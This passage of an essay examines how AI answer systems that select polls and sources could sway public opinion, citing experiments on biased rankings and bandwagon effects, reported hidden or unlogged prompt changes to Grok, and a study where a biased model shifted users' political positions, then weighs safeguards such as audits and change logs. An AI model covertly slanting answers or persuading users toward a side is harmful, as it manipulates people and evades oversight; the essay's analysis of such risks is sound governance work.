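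Pew's study of Americans' browsing in March 2025 found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI summary, and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in just 1% of visits. Some of them only wanted an opening time or a spelling, so they had nothing to check. But checking is a weak defence against selection even when users do it. A user who follows the link to the 54% poll can confirm that the poll is competent and found 54%, but won't see which other polls were left out.

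In experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had undecided participants research two candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favourable to one of them first. The biased rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more, and most participants showed no sign of noticing the bias. In several of the experiments, though, the participants were Americans judging candidates in an Australian election. They knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no other source. The pages also contained arguments rather than polls, so the experiments are better evidence about slanted news than about whether a reported majority persuades people.

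Reported majorities can sway opinion through the bandwagon effect, people's tendency to join what they believe is the winning side. In 2014 the economist David Rothschild and the political scientist Neil Malhotra gave Americans different figures for public support of a policy and found that people moved somewhat towards the majority. Election studies generally find small effects, and some voters move the other way out of sympathy for the underdog. Conversation may persuade people more than a number alone. Belshaw's *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT* describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, especially if nobody had told them about the bias.

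A figure in an AI answer could influence later polls. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor found a similar effect in online ratings in 2013. They gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site one favourable vote as soon as they appeared, and those comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average than comments left alone. An unfavourable vote had no lasting effect, because later readers corrected it. All the later votes came from real people, so nobody could tell from the final ratings that the researchers had influenced them. However, clicking an arrow is much easier than changing one's mind about assisted dying, and nobody appears to have traced a figure from an AI answer into later polls.

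Such influence would also be hard to detect. An audit that compares a system's answer with a new survey can detect the 3.75-point tilt, but not any change in public opinion that the system has already caused, because the survey's respondents now genuinely hold the changed opinions.

The argument also tacitly assumes that changing the sources changes the answer. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, is a partial counterexample. Brookings found that it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, and still scored on the liberal side of both quizzes. It runs on technology from Perplexity, and many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. But the quizzes measured the model's own positions, and a system probably depends more on its sources when it needs a current figure for public support.

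The argument is plausible for unfamiliar questions and for issues on which the public is closely divided, but weak for a two-to-one majority on a familiar subject. A system that adjusted its own behavior to public opinion could presumably spread a view through that behavior as well as through the figures it reported, even to people who never asked what the public thinks.

### Editors, rival systems and informed users

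Editors and broadcasters have always chosen which polls the public hears about. AI systems differ mainly in that their choices are harder to see. A newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers, so rivals, academics and politicians can read it and complain. An AI system selects sources anew for each question and shows the result to one person, so a bias could affect millions of answers before anyone collected enough of them to notice. Publishing more about how AI systems select sources would reduce this difference.

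Competition between AI systems is a better reply. Different models mostly use different sources, and Convovo's forced choices went in opposite directions. Someone who consulted both Grok and GPT would at least learn that they disagree. But competition doesn't help with errors that the systems share. According to Free Systems, even Democrats in its study agreed that almost all the models leaned left on contentious questions. Many people also use only one system, and two rivals could split the market by each telling one party's supporters that most people agree with them.

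Users can also ask for other sources. Even rewording a question can help, as it did when Willison asked Grok whom "one" should support. But users have to suspect a problem first, and they can't override a domain filter. If the operator has blocked a pollster's website, users who ask for that pollster's figures will get nothing, or a second-hand report from a permitted site.

### Safeguards and their costs

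| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published source rules and a change log | Secret exclusions; quiet changes before an election | Helps manipulators meet the rules; useless if incomplete |
| Separating those who choose sources from those who gain | Self-serving choices by owners, sales staff or sponsors | Slower decisions; somebody still makes the appointments |
| Outside audit | Tilts that the operator missed or concealed | Expensive; can't detect opinion the system has already changed |
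| Citizen panel | Rules that reflect only the operator's idea of a fair source | Small panels can be unrepresentative; too slow for daily decisions |
| Several competing feeds | Dependence on one person's selection | Higher costs; weak sources may get equal prominence |
| Right of appeal | Mistaken or vindictive exclusion of an outlet or pollster | Partisan sites will use it too |
| Limits on what retrieved opinion may change | Damage from any tilt that gets past the other safeguards | A less responsive system |

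Publishing the rules takes little effort, and users' scrutiny of Grok's instructions has already led xAI to withdraw one. But a log is only useful if it is complete. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on a sentence in the prompt that Willison couldn't find in the company's published history. Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. The hidden tokens that Convovo found in 2026 suggest that outsiders still can't see everything.

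In its Model Spec, OpenAI makes a broader promise never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also explains that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, and the Spec doesn't list sources. An opinion feed needs a separate log of its permitted sites, inclusion rules, contracts and refresh dates, with a reason for every change. The operator could publish the log but show its methods for detecting planted sites only to auditors, so that future sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon* can't use them to evade detection.

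Even complete disclosure has limits. Epstein and colleagues repeated the ranking experiment in 2017 with 3,600 people in 39 countries, this time warning some of them about the bias. Biased rankings shifted preferences by 39% without a warning, 22% with a brief one and 14% with a more detailed one. The effect disappeared only when the researchers alternated the results so that neither candidate's pages dominated the top.

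That is a good reason to maintain competing feeds as well as publish the rules. Two teams could choose polls independently, and the system could report both results whenever they differ by more than a few points. In the ten-poll example, a user would see 46% and 54%, and that the method decides which side has the majority. Both teams should have to meet the same minimum standard, or a campaign group's favourite polls could get the same prominence as everyone else's. The two feeds would still share any error common to the polling industry.

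Separation of duties limits what one employee can change alone. xAI blamed a single employee for the February 2025 instruction. The Decoder reports that in May another staff member, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and that Grok then repeated such claims in public. If these accounts are accurate, requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped both changes. It wouldn't stop an owner who can dismiss both people. To limit the owner's power, an operator would need approvers with fixed terms whom neither the owner nor the sales department could remove because of an unwelcome decision, though someone would still have to appoint them.

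A citizen panel could decide the questions that have no technical answer, such as whether polls by campaign groups should count. Its members should decide without seeing which result each rule produces. OpenAI has already surveyed the public on model behaviour, although its staff kept the final decision. A larger panel is more likely to reflect the population's view. If 40% of the population favours one rule, a random panel of 12 has about a 16% chance of containing a majority for it, compared with less than 2% for a panel of 100. Members would also need to meet more than once, because pollsters and websites change.

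An appeal process would give an excluded pollster or outlet the reason for the decision and a review by someone who didn't make it. That would help a genuine one-person newsroom that an automatic check had mistaken for a planted site. People whose views are missing are less likely to benefit. A disability group, for example, may never discover that its newsletter isn't in the feed. Anyone who can identify a missing source, not only its owner, should therefore be able to appeal.

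The most important safeguard for a system that adjusts its own conduct is a limit on what retrieved opinion may change. Nobody appears to have tested such limits, so setting them requires judgment. Public opinion could reasonably influence how much background the system gives about assisted dying or which concerns it addresses first. It shouldn't influence what the system states as fact, whether it treats members of an unpopular group fairly, or whether it explains what the law allows. OpenAI's Model Spec could accommodate this because it separates hard rules that nobody using the model can override from defaults that they can. An operator could let the feed adjust only some of the defaults.

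These limits would make the system slower to follow a real change in public values, which is the danger that Tomašev and colleagues modelled. People can reduce the delay by reviewing the limits at set intervals, with evidence from more than one feed. The rules for choosing sources should stay outside the system's control. Otherwise, a feed dominated by one newspaper might show that the public trusts that newspaper most, and the system could respond by using it even more.
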